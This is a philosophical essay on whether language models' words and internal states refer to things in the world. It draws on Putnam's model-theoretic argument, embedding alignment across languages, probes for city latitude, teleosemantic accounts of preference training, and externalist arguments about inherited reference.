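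The panel is less of a problem for Piantadosi and Hill than it first appears. They can reply that "It is cold" also has a role, through its links with coats, ice and heating, and that nothing in the panel has such links. The panel does not show that a model's sentences express nothing true or false, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue separately. Piantadosi and Hill's reply works only if a very large structure can give words meaning when a small one cannot, and Putnam's argument applies to structures of any size.

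### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

Putnam gave this argument in the same 1976 address in which he described speakers by degrees of confirmation. It uses "model" in the logician's sense, for a collection of objects, with relations among them, that makes every sentence of a theory true. As Putnam sets it out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take a theory that is consistent and has every other virtue we could want, such as simplicity and agreement with all our observations. Leave open whether it is true. Suppose that the world contains infinitely many things, and that the theory implies this.
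2. By a theorem of logic, a theory like this has models of every infinite size. Choose one with exactly as many objects as the world has.
3. Pair each object in the model with one thing in the world, so that nothing is left over on either side.
4. Copy the model's relations across. If "purrs" applies to an object in the model, let it apply to that object's partner in the world.
5. Every sentence of the theory is now true of the world.

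Suppose, as a small example, that a theory consists of two sentences, "Lyon is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France". Let "Lyon" refer to a spoon, "Paris" to a cup and "France" to a sparrow, and let "is the capital of" apply only to the spoon and the sparrow, in that order. Both sentences are then true. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* describes a version that only reshuffles the things in the world, so that "cat" might apply to cherries, with the other words reinterpreted to match.

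If the only requirement is that the theory should come out true, an interpretation on which "Lyon" refers to a spoon meets it as well as ours does, however much we want to object. Putnam used this argument against the view that even an ideal theory might be false. It also raises a problem for language models, because a representation must be able to be wrong. If a model's states stood for whatever made their structure fit, a model that answered "Lyon" would never be wrong about anything.

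In a related case, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, a language with the grammar of English but different meanings. If the text were the same, training would produce the same weights. Putnam's construction shows how to change the meanings of all the words together so that the true sentences stay true. This answers the objection that the case is far-fetched because people who used "cat" for cherries would hardly write that cats purr, since "purr" could change its meaning as well.

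The argument does not apply to a language model as it stands, because it starts from a consistent theory, while a model learns from text full of contradictions, fiction and lies. To apply it, someone would first have to say which of the model's sentences or states express its beliefs.

### Twenty-four ways to read the months

Putnam's argument depends on invented relations, such as the one between the spoon and the sparrow. The circle of months in language models shows that structure can fail to settle what a word refers to even when the relation is as ordinary as distance on the calendar.

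Suppose that twelve unlabelled points lie evenly spaced on a ring, and that we know only that neighbouring points stand for neighbouring months. If we number the months from 1 to 12, we can shift them all by the same amount or reverse their order and then shift them:

$$x \mapsto x + k \qquad \text{or} \qquad x \mapsto k - x \pmod{12}$$

Each formula allows twelve values of k, so the ring maps onto itself in 24 ways. A shift of six sends January to July and February to August. A reversal with k = 2 leaves January and July in place and swaps February with December. All 24 mappings preserve every distance. If we also know which direction is forward in time, we can rule out the reversals, but twelve shifts remain, so any point could still be January.

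In *Putnam's Paradox* (1997), Bas van Fraassen makes a similar point about a sphere. We can name a North Pole on the Earth because we can identify a spot on it independently, but every point on a perfect geometric sphere is like every other, so we cannot pick one out to be the pole.

Other words can help identify which point is January only if those words already refer to something. "Snow" appears near "January", so the point with the closest links to "snow" should belong to the northern winter. But if we can reinterpret "snow" as sunshine, and change "cold", "ski" and "beach" to match, the half-turn from January to July fits again. Something close to this happens between hemispheres. In New Zealand, people ski in July and go to the beach in January, so matching seasonal words from a British and a New Zealand newspaper could pair January with July. "Christmas" would rule out that pairing,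 since it falls in December in both countries, but only if we already knew what "Christmas" named.

Lewis's *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) describes how the remedy works when some words already refer. A detective introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, and the name gets its reference from the older words in the description. The detective could also introduce two names together for a couple who committed the murders, and the names of the twelve months could get their references as a group in the same way. But Lewis points out that this explains only how to get more reference when we already have some. If we try it with the whole vocabulary at once, there are no older words to rely on, and Putnam's argument applies.

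The rings in real embeddings are less regular than this one, and a lopsided ring has fewer symmetries. But an irregularity helps identify the months only if it matches something about them. For example, May sits off the circle because "may" is also a verb, which doesn't indicate when in the year the month falls.

### Natural structure and causes

Lewis found Putnam's conclusion incredible and took the argument to show that something besides the truth of our theories limits what words refer to. He adopted G. H. Merrill's proposal that some things and classes are more natural than others and so are better candidates for reference. The class of all silver things is fairly natural. An object made up of the coffee in Lewis's cup, the ink in one of his sentences, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe is a very poor candidate, though he could still refer to it. For Lewis, the best interpretation of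 a language balances making its sentences true against choosing natural referents.

This works for the spoon and the sparrow. The objects are ordinary, but the relation we invented between them is not natural, so an interpretation that uses it ranks below one about cities and countries. The approach could apply to a machine as easily as to a person, because it depends on the referents and not on what the speaker thinks or intends. But it does not help with the ring of months, because July is as natural as January, and distance in time is the same relation under all 24 mappings. Natural structure could settle what a whole vocabulary refers to only if the overall pattern were asymmetrical enough to fit the world in just one way.

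Many philosophers would instead explain a word's reference by the causal chain between a thing and the people who use its name. Putnam replied that this only adds another sentence to our theory, and that the word "causes" needs a reference as much as "cat" does. Lewis answered that the causal connection itself constrains reference, whether or not our theory describes it. Lewis seems right, which would mean that structure alone does not determine what words refer to, since two identical structures can have different causal histories.

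Van Fraassen thinks we can escape the paradox without any such addition. When we talk about our own language, we can say that an interpretation is wrong unless it assigns cats to "cat". The argument has force only for a language we do not speak, such as one that anthropologists know only from recordings. Unsurprisingly, they could not work out what its words refer to from the recordings alone. This is a good defence of the words we use ourselves, but we do not speak in vectors, so we cannot interpret a model's states by appealing to our own understanding of them. A model that begins training on nothing but text is also in much the same position as the anthropologists.

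### Matching two embedding spaces

Engineers have nevertheless used structure alone to translate words. Suppose, for example, that in an English embedding the distance from "cat" to "dog" is 2, from "dog" to "car" is 4 and from "cat" to "car" is 5. A German embedding has three unlabeled points, P, Q and R. The distance from P to Q is 5, from Q to R is 2 and from P to R is 4. Only Q is 2 from one point and 5 from the other, so it must match "cat". P then matches "car", and R matches "dog". We have found the German words for all three without a dictionary. If all the distances had been equal, all six possible matchings would have fit equally well.

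Real embeddings cover thousands of words, and the distances between them match only roughly across languages. Søgaard recounts that early methods needed some known word pairs to start from, such as the numbers from 1 to 50 or a few dozen loan words. Later methods did not need them because they trained two networks against each other. One network moves the first language's vectors into the second language's space, and the other is trained to tell the moved vectors from the second language's own. When it no longer can, the nearest neighbour of a moved word is a guess at its translation. By 2018, researchers had used such matches as a starting point for full translation systems trained on separate collections of text in each language.

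The method does not always work. In a 2018 paper, Mareike Hartmann, Yova Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard asked why it is "so hard" to align English embeddings from different algorithms, even though the two vocabularies are the same. More recent results are stronger. Søgaard cites 2025 work by Rishi Jha and colleagues as evidence that different models have very similar geometries. Yuan and Søgaard also matched models closely to the Othello board without labelled examples, though Othello is a very small and regular world.

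Researchers have also compared language models with systems that did not learn from text. Jiaang Li and colleagues matched language models with computer vision models, which had different designs, data and tasks. The matching needed a very small amount of supervision. Other teams have compared language models with databases of facts and with recordings of brain activity. Søgaard admits that poor measures of performance weaken some of the brain studies, and he finds the evidence convincing mainly because so many studies reach similar conclusions.

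These results count against the idea that a model's geometry is an arbitrary product of its training. Languages and cameras have little in common except the world that people describe and photograph, so the world is a plausible source of the shared structure. Søgaard also answers the objection that any structure can fit any other if we are free to invent relations. The experimenters do not invent them, because they fix the measure of distance, usually the cosine, before they look for a match.

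But matching two descriptions to each other does not show that either matches the world. English and French copies of *The Lord of the Rings* should produce similar embeddings for the places of Middle-earth, and a good method might pair the names correctly even though none of them refers to a real place. Two accurate descriptions can also be matched incorrectly, as the newspapers from Britain and New Zealand might be.

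Matching words with images is more informative because cats reflected the light recorded in photographs of them. If a method pairs "cat" with the right group of images, it connects the word to something that cats caused. But the researchers made this connection, and a text-only model that never uses it may be no more connected to cats than before. The method also maps words only to another set of vectors. Van Fraassen argues that we can specify a mapping from words to the world only if we can describe the world independently. In these experiments, the researchers supply that description when they decide which images show cats and check the pairs.

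Søgaard distinguishes weak referential semantics, a link to some other representation of the world, from strong referential semantics, a link to the world itself. He claims experimental support only for the weak kind.

### Søgaard's six positions

Søgaard uses these results to choose between five positions that other writers have taken. He asks whether a model's words or states get meaning from their relations to each other, which he calls inferential semantics, and whether they also refer. If they do, the reference could come from the model's internal structure or from its links with people.

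| Position | Inferential meaning | Reference through internal structure | Reference through links with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bender and Koller; John Searle | no | no | no |
| 2. Piantadosi and Hill; William Rapaport | yes | no | no |
| 3. Søgaard's earlier work; Ellie Pavlick | yes | yes | no |
| 4. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen | yes | no | yes |
| 5. Patrick Butlin; Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière | yes | no | chatbots only |
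| 6. Søgaard's proposal | yes | yes | yes |

If we treat "chatbots only" as a separate yes-or-no question, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Four make no sense, because reference cannot both depend on being a chatbot and not depend on it, which leaves twelve.

Søgaard thinks the first two positions differ less than they seem to. To infer that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle, a model needs the information that a car is a vehicle. Whether we call this information syntax or meaning depends partly on how we define syntax. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport (2002) accepts both descriptions, arguing that syntax is enough for understanding language because a word's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions.

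Søgaard moves from the second position to the third by arguing that models must have learned more than syntax or inferential relations, because they support translation without a dictionary and could not do so if they had learned only those. This is the weakest step in his case, because two languages with similar patterns of inference could be matched whether or not their words referred to anything. For example, the Russian name for the bishop in chess is "slon", which means "elephant". Someone with the rules of chess in both languages could match "slon" with "bishop" from the moves alone, although neither word refers to a clergyman or an elephant on the board.

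Against the fifth position, Søgaard imagines a model that already converses so well that further training on human feedback changes none of its weights. The original model and the resulting chatbot are identical, but the fifth position implies that only the chatbot's words refer. If copies of both spread across the internet, whether a copy's words refer would depend on which one it came from. Søgaard finds this absurd. But a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in their history, and the Twin Earth thought experiment has led many philosophers to accept that reference can depend on history too.

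Søgaard's better objection to the fourth position is that it would count too many models as understanding language. If contact with human text were enough, a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would qualify. He also points out that training starts from random weights, so the text's history does not fully determine what a model becomes.

His sixth position allows both internal structure and links with people to contribute to meaning, in proportions that vary from word to word. He suggests that structure contributes more to the meaning of colour words, and that a chain of earlier speakers contributes more to the meaning of proper names. The names of the months seem to need both. The ring could supply their order, and people's use of "January" could determine which point on the ring it names.

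## Whether a model's states are about text or about the world

Cities have an order too, from south to north, and linear probes can recover it from a model's states. A good probe applied to the state at the name "Rome" gives a latitude of about 42 degrees north. Suppose this state passes the tests for use and error, and so represents something. It might represent how far north Rome is, or a fact about the word "Rome", such as which other words writers use with it.

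The two readings differ on what counts as a mistake. Rome, at 41.9 degrees, is slightly further north than New York, at 40.7. But New York has much colder winters, so its name probably appears more often with "snow" and "blizzard". If a model's states put New York further north, they are wrong on the world reading, but on the text reading they may be an accurate record of which words appear with each name.

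### Why information cannot decide

In a text-only model, latitude can affect a state only by affecting text. Information theory has a rule for chains like this, the data processing inequality, which implies that the state cannot carry more information about latitude than about the text:

$$I(\text{latitude}; \text{state}) \le I(\text{text}; \text{state})$$

Suppose half of all cities are northern and half are southern, and the words around a city's name indicate the correct half 90% of the time. Suppose also that a model's state matches the half those words indicate 90% of the time, whichever half the city is in. The state matches the city's true half in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. It carries about 0.53 bits of information about the half the words indicate and 0.32 bits about the true half.

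A theory of content needs a criterion other than amount of information to determine whether a model's state represents the world or the text that describes it. If a state represented whatever it carried the most information about, the states of every text-only model would represent text, and no experiment would be needed to settle the question. But the same rule would imply that people see only patterns of light on their retinas, because their visual information about cities arrives through those patterns.

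A model's state could also represent something between latitude and text, such as which country a place is in. *World Properties without World Models* measured how well probes ordered places within a single country, after subtracting the country's average. A rule that used only each place's country would score zero. None of the sets of vectors compared, including Llama-2-7B's internal states, scored well. The state at "Rome" may therefore carry little information about latitude beyond the fact that Rome is in Italy.

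### From the city to the state

Causal-informational theories hold that a state represents something because of a causal or statistical link between them, but they differ over how reliable the link must be. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, Dretske held that a state carries the information that a claim is true only if the claim is certain given the state and some background conditions. Probes recover latitude only roughly, so by this definition the state at "Rome" probably doesn't carry the information that Rome is at 42 degrees. Other philosophers require only that the state make the claim more probable, which is a much easier condition to meet.

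A chain of causes certainly connects Rome's location to the model's states, since people would have written differently about Rome if it had been somewhere else. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that such a chain can connect a model's states to the world even though it passes through other people. On a causal-informational theory, then, the model's state at the word "Rome" could be about Rome's latitude.

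However, the state could also be about many other things. The same chain connects it to Rome's climate, to what writers believe about Rome, and to the words they use. Dretske tried to allow for error by asking what a state carried information about while the system was learning, but during pretraining the state carried information about all of these.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, adds that words often occur without the things they name. People write about coconuts when there are none nearby, and about places that do not exist. This matters less for latitude, because Rome's latitude is the same wherever the writer is.

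### Whether the model exploits the match

Structural-correspondence theories start from a match between relations. For example, Rome is north of Cairo, and a model's state at the word "Rome" lies further along a certain direction than its state at "Cairo". If the same is true of most pairs of cities, the order of the states along that direction roughly matches the order of the cities from south to north.

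Putnam's argument showed that a match alone is too easy to find, so Williams also requires the system to exploit the match in a way that explains its success at some task. Rats may do this with place cells, neurons that each become active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to excite each other strongly. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain runs this network while the rat is not moving and uses it to find the shortest way to a goal. The plan works because the connections match the layout of the ground.

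Williams divides exploitation into two conditions for a language model. One is causal sensitivity, which applies the test for use to relations. Later processing must respond to the relation between two states, not just to each state. Replacing the vector at a single name, as in the experiments on capitals, does not test this. For latitude, we would need evidence that a model compares the positions of its states for Rome and New York along the latitude direction when asked which city is further north.

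Williams's best evidence of causal sensitivity concerns a different relation, the one between countries and their capitals. In 2024 Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that certain layers of some models get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector. Adding the same vector to a state that would have produced "China" pushed the model towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but the results suggest that some models use this relation. Williams cautions that researchers have to test each relation separately.

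The other condition, success relevance, requires that the model do better at its task the more closely its states match what they are supposed to represent. To apply it, we have to know the task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that keeps printing "Warsaw" now fails at naming capitals but still succeeds at predicting what people write. Williams proposes to identify the task by which outcomes training reinforced. Success then means giving probable continuations for a base model, and can also mean giving true answers for a model later trained on human preferences.

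The whole model's task still does not determine what each state represents. A base model continuing an essay by someone who is bad at geography might start from the correct latitudes and then add likely mistakes, or it might work directly from patterns among names. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of texts that its makers consider appropriate. But he treats the model as a tool that, like a street map, represents something for its users, so his conclusion is compatible with either reading of the state at "Rome".

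Williams suggests an experiment to decide between the readings. Researchers would adjust a model's states to match the world more closely and, separately, to match the statistics of words more closely. Whichever adjustment improved performance more would show which match the model relies on. Better performance would mean assigning higher probabilities to what people actually write for a base model, and giving more true answers for a model trained to be accurate. The test needs cases where the structure of the world differs from that of the word statistics. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital.

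Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023 with two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They used probes to find the directions for latitude and longitude, then pushed the state at a city's name towards or away from the correct coordinates. Pushing it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and pushing it closer made them slightly better. Williams identifies two gaps in this evidence. Chen and colleagues scored the answers against the facts, although both models had learned only to predict text, and they did not try changing how closely the state matched word statistics.

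Their question about countries may also be a poor test of latitude. If cities in the same country have similar states, pushing "Tokyo" away from its coordinates may just push it out of the group of Japanese cities. Asking whether Milan is north of Rome would be a better test, because both cities are in Italy.

On Williams's theory, then, the state at "Rome" could represent a real latitude, but nobody has shown that it does. Even this possibility depends on more than structure, because the theory uses the model's training history to determine the model's task.

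### What next-token training selects

According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to carry information about, so the frog's state could represent flies and be wrong when a bee triggers it.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin uses this approach to argue that the states of models like GPT-3 are about text. A state's function depends on the function of the whole system, and training adjusted GPT-3 only according to how well it predicted the next token. People can use the model to answer trivia questions, but that use did not shape it, just as opening paint tins did not shape the screwdriver. Butlin thinks that information about which sentences are common is enough to explain GPT-3's correct answers, since common sentences are often true. He expects such a model to repeat common misconceptions too. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) similarly argue in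 *AI assertion* that the sentences of a model with only next-token training do not have the function of describing anything.

This argument has the same difficulty as Titus's inference from training, since a system can serve one end by tracking something else. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from further functions it may perform by doing so. They argue, tentatively, that prediction alone can sometimes select for states that track the world, because there are far more sentences about the world than facts. For instance, 1,000 cities form 499,500 pairs, and there are many ways to say which city in a pair is further north. A model that stored the 1,000 latitudes could predict all those sentences without storing any of them.

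This is a good reason to expect something like latitudes inside a model, but not to think that they are about the world rather than about text. Prediction favours latitudes as writers report them, so if most writers mistakenly believed that New York was north of Rome, the best numbers for predicting their sentences would place New York further north.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example, Othello-GPT, does not have this problem. Its training games followed the rules exactly, so the model would tend to make wrong predictions if its state was wrong about the board, but not if its state was correct. A model trained on text about geography can have a correct state and still be penalised because a writer was mistaken. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case, and expect pretraining to produce states about the world only in limited domains.

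### Whether raters reward truth

The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), requires two things for a state to be about the world. The state must have a suitable causal and informational link to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. In their stronger argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training on human preferences can supply this history. When raters prefer accurate answers, training strengthens states that help produce them. Accuracy depends on the world, so these states acquire the function of tracking the world, and they can have this function even if the model still makes mistakes.

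Their example uses direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model directly on pairs of answers. For each pair, let a⁺ be the answer that the rater preferred and a⁻ the one that the rater rejected. The training reduces

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P_{\text{new}}(a^+)}{P_{\text{old}}(a^+)} - \beta \log \frac{P_{\text{new}}(a^-)}{P_{\text{old}}(a^-)}\right)$$

where σ is the same function as in word2vec, P<sub>old</sub> and P<sub>new</sub> are the model's probabilities before and during this training, and β controls how far it may move from the old ones. The training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Truth has no term of its own in the formula, and matters only if it affects which answer the rater chose.

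In the example, Coelho Mollo and Millière stipulate that the judges rank answers solely by how truthful they are, but real raters can only rank them by how truthful they seem. Suppose 100 raters see the question "Which is further north, Rome or New York?", and 65 choose "New York" because they think of its winters. If x is the expression inside the large brackets, with "New York" as a⁺, the total penalty is lowest when σ(x) = 0.65, which gives x = log(65/35) ≈ 0.62. Because x is positive, training makes the false answer more probable relative to the true one.

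A defender could reply that selection is never perfect. Most raters are right about most cities, and frogs sometimes swallow things that are not flies. But a frog gets no nourishment from a pellet that looks like a fly, so its reward depends on what it has caught, whereas a model gets the same reward for a convincing falsehood as for a truth. "Seems true to raters" therefore explains all of the model's rewards, while "is true" explains only some of them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network that has learned to predict raters' preferences from text normally supplies the reward in place of the raters themselves.

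The strength of this objection depends on what the raters do. If they look up both cities in an atlas, or a program compares each answer with surveyed coordinates, the reward depends much more closely on where the cities are. Butlin and Viebahn allow that models fine-tuned for "groundedness" or "correctness" may produce sentences whose function is to describe things. But an answer usually counts as grounded if a source supports it, so a model can give a grounded but incorrect answer by agreeing with a mistaken source.

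### Whether the training shapes the state

Even with perfect raters, preference training would have to affect the state at "Rome". Next-token training had probably already produced the latitude pattern, since researchers have found such patterns in models with no preference training and in simple word embeddings. Preference training also discourages large changes to what the model learned before. It might teach the model to answer more politely or to admit uncertainty without changing the latitude pattern. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects on which the training emphasised accuracy, and raters probably see few questions about latitude.

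Selection can preserve a trait as well as create one. Coelho Mollo and Millière write that states which help to produce true answers persist through later training because they carry information that matters for success. But a state might also persist because nothing in the training affected it. Either explanation could fit the model Søgaard imagined, whose weights human feedback leaves unchanged. The feedback might have corrected that model if it had been wrong, or it might never have tested the relevant state.

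Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by altering the state in a copy of the model before preference training, shifting the latitudes so that many cities are in the wrong order. They would then train the copy on the usual preference data. If the training moved the latitudes back towards their true values, that would be good evidence that it selects for accurate latitudes. If the latitudes stayed wrong, or the model learned to answer correctly some other way, the original state probably survived only because the training had no effect on it.

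### Cities that are close only in text

To separate latitude from word co-occurrence, researchers need cities that are far apart but whose names appear together as often as those of nearby cities. Nouméa, the capital of the French territory of New Caledonia, is a natural candidate. It lies at 22 degrees south in the Pacific, but much of what people write about it also mentions France and Paris. But those texts also mention that it is in the Pacific, so a model could place Nouméa correctly from a richer set of word associations. Invented cities would give researchers more control.

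In a simpler experiment, *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained small transformers on lists of moves by a walker on a grid, who had to reach a fixed endpoint after 20 steps. In one version, obstacles left the walker with the same two equally probable moves from three different squares, although the longer routes from those squares differed. A network could therefore predict the next move from any of the three without distinguishing between them. Yet the walker's coordinates were easy to read from an early stage of the transformers, and later layers converted them into probabilities for the next move. Recurrent networks, an older design, predicted equally well but had no separate stage of this kind.

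The transformers had learned more than they needed to make the next prediction. But a walker's position is the sum of its moves, and those moves were the network's text, so the early stage could calculate the average move by averaging tokens. The experiment can therefore distinguish position from next-move statistics, but not from the text.

With an invented continent, researchers could specify the map and the text independently. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* models the co-occurrence of US state names as falling with distance d, in degrees, in proportion to

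$$e^{-d/20}$$

Suppose the town of Velm is at 60 degrees north and Tarro is directly south of it at 20 degrees north. By this formula, their names should co-occur at about 0.14 of the level for two towns in the same place. The researchers write enough stories about a football rivalry between the towns to raise this to 0.78, the level for towns 5 degrees apart. Other sentences give directions between each town and its neighbours, and the length of its midsummer day, about 19 hours in Velm and 13 in Tarro. The researchers set the towns' climates at random so that a state that tracks cold winters cannot be mistaken for one that tracks latitude.

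They train a model on these texts, fit a latitude probe to towns without rivals, and apply the probe to Velm. They then shift Velm's state south along the probe's direction. The two readings predict different results.

| Test | If the state tracks latitude | If the state tracks the company of names |
|---|---|---|
| Read Velm's latitude with the probe | about 60 degrees | well below 60, pulled towards Tarro |
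| Shift Velm's state south and ask about midsummer | a shorter day | little change, or a general drift towards words used with Tarro |
| Shift Velm's state south and ask about its football rival | still Tarro | answers about the rival may change too |
| Ask which of Velm and a town at 50 degrees is further north, a pair no text compares | Velm | often the other town |

The researchers would also make Williams's comparison by moving the model's states for all the rival towns closer to the map in one copy of the model and closer to the co-occurrence pattern in another.

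In a later essay on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a third possibility, that a model's states have "alien" contents, which track real features of the world but do not match human concepts. A state might combine latitude with distance from the sea, for example, because the combination helps with prediction.

Results in the latitude column would rule out simple co-occurrence as the content of Velm's state. A defender of the text reading could still say the state stands for what the texts as a whole imply about Velm, since the directions and day lengths are text too. What the texts imply would differ from Velm's real latitude only if the texts were consistently wrong. For example, every writer might rely on an atlas that wrongly puts Velm at 65 degrees, and give directions and a day length to match. The probe would then output about 65, and every intervention would give the same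 result on both readings.

Later training could change what the state is about. If raters who had measured Velm's latitude corrected the model's answers, and the probe's reading moved to 60, there would be good reason, on a teleosemantic theory, to say that the state's function was to track where Velm is. If the raters relied on the same atlas instead, they would reward 65 while trying to reward the truth. A teleosemanticist would then have to decide whether the state got its function from the raters' aim or from the answers they rewarded.

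## Whether a model's outputs inherit meaning from human speakers

The sentence a model prints about the town may have a meaning regardless of what the model's state at "Velm" is about. The sentences in a printed atlas are true or false because its authors used words that already referred to places. Several philosophers think that a language model's sentences similarly get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text. If they are right, the printed "Paris" could refer to Paris even if no vector in the model stood for anything.

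### What a word refers to and what its speaker knows

The idea that a model's outputs inherit meaning from human speakers relies on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. The best-known argument for externalism is Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, in which a woman on Earth and her duplicate on Twin Earth each call a liquid "water". The liquid on Earth is H₂O, and the one on Twin Earth is a different compound, which Putnam called XYZ. He concluded that the women's words refer to different liquids even in 1750, when neither woman knows any chemistry.

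Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, reject the idea that the two words had the same meaning until chemists analysed the liquids. They argue that the chemists discovered what water was and did not give the word a new meaning.

The same reasoning applies to training text. Suppose people on both planets had invented computers before chemistry, written exactly the same sentences, and trained a model on them in exactly the same way. The two models would have the same weights, and both might print "Water covers most of the planet". If their words inherit reference, the sentence is about H₂O on one planet and XYZ on the other. Nobody could find this difference by examining the models, so even a complete explanation of what produced the sentence would not determine what it refers to.

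Putnam also described a "division of linguistic labour". Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, and know only that both are trees. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", he has said something false, so his word "beech" must refer to beeches. Putnam's explanation was that the speaker relies on experts who can tell the trees apart. A community can therefore use a word to refer to the right kind of tree even if most of its members could not identify that tree themselves.

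Kripke gave a similar account of names. On an older view, associated with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whoever fits the description a speaker connects with it. Kripke's counterexamples included the name of the physicist Richard Feynman. Feynman's parents named him and talked about him to their friends, and the name passed from speaker to speaker. Someone at the far end of this chain can refer to Feynman without knowing anything that distinguishes him from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann. A speaker can also refer to someone while holding false beliefs about him. People who think Einstein invented the atomic bomb are wrong about Einstein, so their word "Einstein" must refer to him.

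But Kripke added the condition that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the speaker she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she has started a new chain. Much of the dispute about language models is over whether they can meet this condition and whether they have to.

### Models as members of the community

Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism to a student called Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It falsely states that Peano proved arithmetic to be incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano. The name in his message refers to Peano, even though Luke's only real belief about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, they would say nothing, because no chain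 of speakers would connect their marks to Peano.

If a model trained on Luke's sentence prints it, Mandelkern and Linzen think the model is more like Luke than like the ants. They argue that reference requires the right historical link to a thing, but not experience of it or accurate beliefs about it. A model's training text has such links, since people wrote it with words that already referred. The remaining premise is that the model belongs to the linguistic community, so that its words continue these links. They set aside whether the model itself, as opposed to its words, refers to anything.

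An externalist can accept most of this, but it is doubtful that models belong to the linguistic community. As evidence that they do, Mandelkern and Linzen point out that models use language and respond to people in ways that look ordinary, but they offer this only as a first indication. Putnam imagined a machine that could also converse in this way, and he denied that it referred to anything.

Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine a man called Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen that responds to his brainwaves. Most people would accept that Izzy refers to Peano when he writes about him. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that speakers must have seen or touched something in the outside world. But Izzy also writes "Get me out of here!", and we assume that he wants to get out, so his case doesn't show whether words can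 refer when the user has no intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a speaker may need at least a very light intention to use words as the community does, which a child could have without being able to describe it, but they leave open whether models have one.

### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

Ostertag replies in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history does not settle what it refers to. He relies on a theory of explanation in which to ask why something is the case is to ask why it is the case rather than something else, and a good answer identifies a difference between the two. For example, paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. If John has paresis, untreated syphilis explains why he has it and José, who never had syphilis, does not, but it does not explain why John has it and another untreated patient does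 not.

The history of "water" has the same limitation:

| Substance | Part of the history of "water" on Earth? | Does "water" refer to it? |
|---|---|---|
| H₂O | yes | yes |
| XYZ | no | no |
| Oxygen | yes | no |

History explains why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because oxygen was also present wherever people used the word for H₂O. Ostertag considers the reply that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who apply "water" only to pure samples of H₂O. But chemists also ask for drinking water, or for warm water to keep a reaction at a steady temperature, and some experiments need water with a particular mix of isotopes. Speakers would have to defer to only some of these uses, and it is hard to see how they could do so without beliefs or intentions.

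This is a good objection to the view that history fixes reference without help from minds, but a weaker objection to the idea that models inherit reference. People wanted something to drink and wash with, and these interests may explain why they attached "water" to the liquid rather than to an element in it. Someone who borrows the word later doesn't have to settle again what it refers to, just as Luke doesn't have to pick out Peano from the other mathematicians of his time. The history that a model inherits would then include the intentions of human speakers.

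Ostertag's other point, which is harder to answer, is that Kripke's account also requires an intention from the borrower, so human intentions earlier in the chain are not enough. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either is true.

### Whether design can replace an intention

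Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that a model can borrow a name without an intention. He assumes that models have no mental states, and he distinguishes picking up a name from using it later. Someone who says "Obama" usually has no intention about how to use the name. So for later uses, it is enough that the speaker does not intend to use the name differently, and a system without intentions automatically meets that condition.

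Picking up a name requires more, because something has to keep the newcomer's use in line with earlier use. A person can do this by intending to use the name as others do. Koch argues that a model's design has the same effect, since engineers build models to use words as the training text does. He thinks Kripke could agree, because Kripke wanted to exclude cases like the aardvark, and engineers could do that by building a system in which such cases cannot occur.

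In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green denies that models use words in "just the same way" as their training text. The text might include an apology, or someone's description of a red beach ball she could see, and Koch does not credit models with the ability to apologise or see. But Koch's argument does not require so much similarity. For a model's "Obama" to refer to Obama, training has to preserve the name's reference, not everything people do with the name. Green also thinks Koch overlooked implicit intentions. If we asked a speaker whether she had meant anyone by "Obama" and she said no, we would doubt that she had referred to him.

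The aardvark example is harder for Koch to explain. If a user asks what to call her aardvark, a model may well print "Napoleon" and keep using the name for the animal. The model's design has then not kept the name's reference the same. Koch allows that a chatbot can pick up a name from a user within a conversation, so he could say that the user's request started a new chain. But then the model's design alone does not determine which chain a name belongs to.

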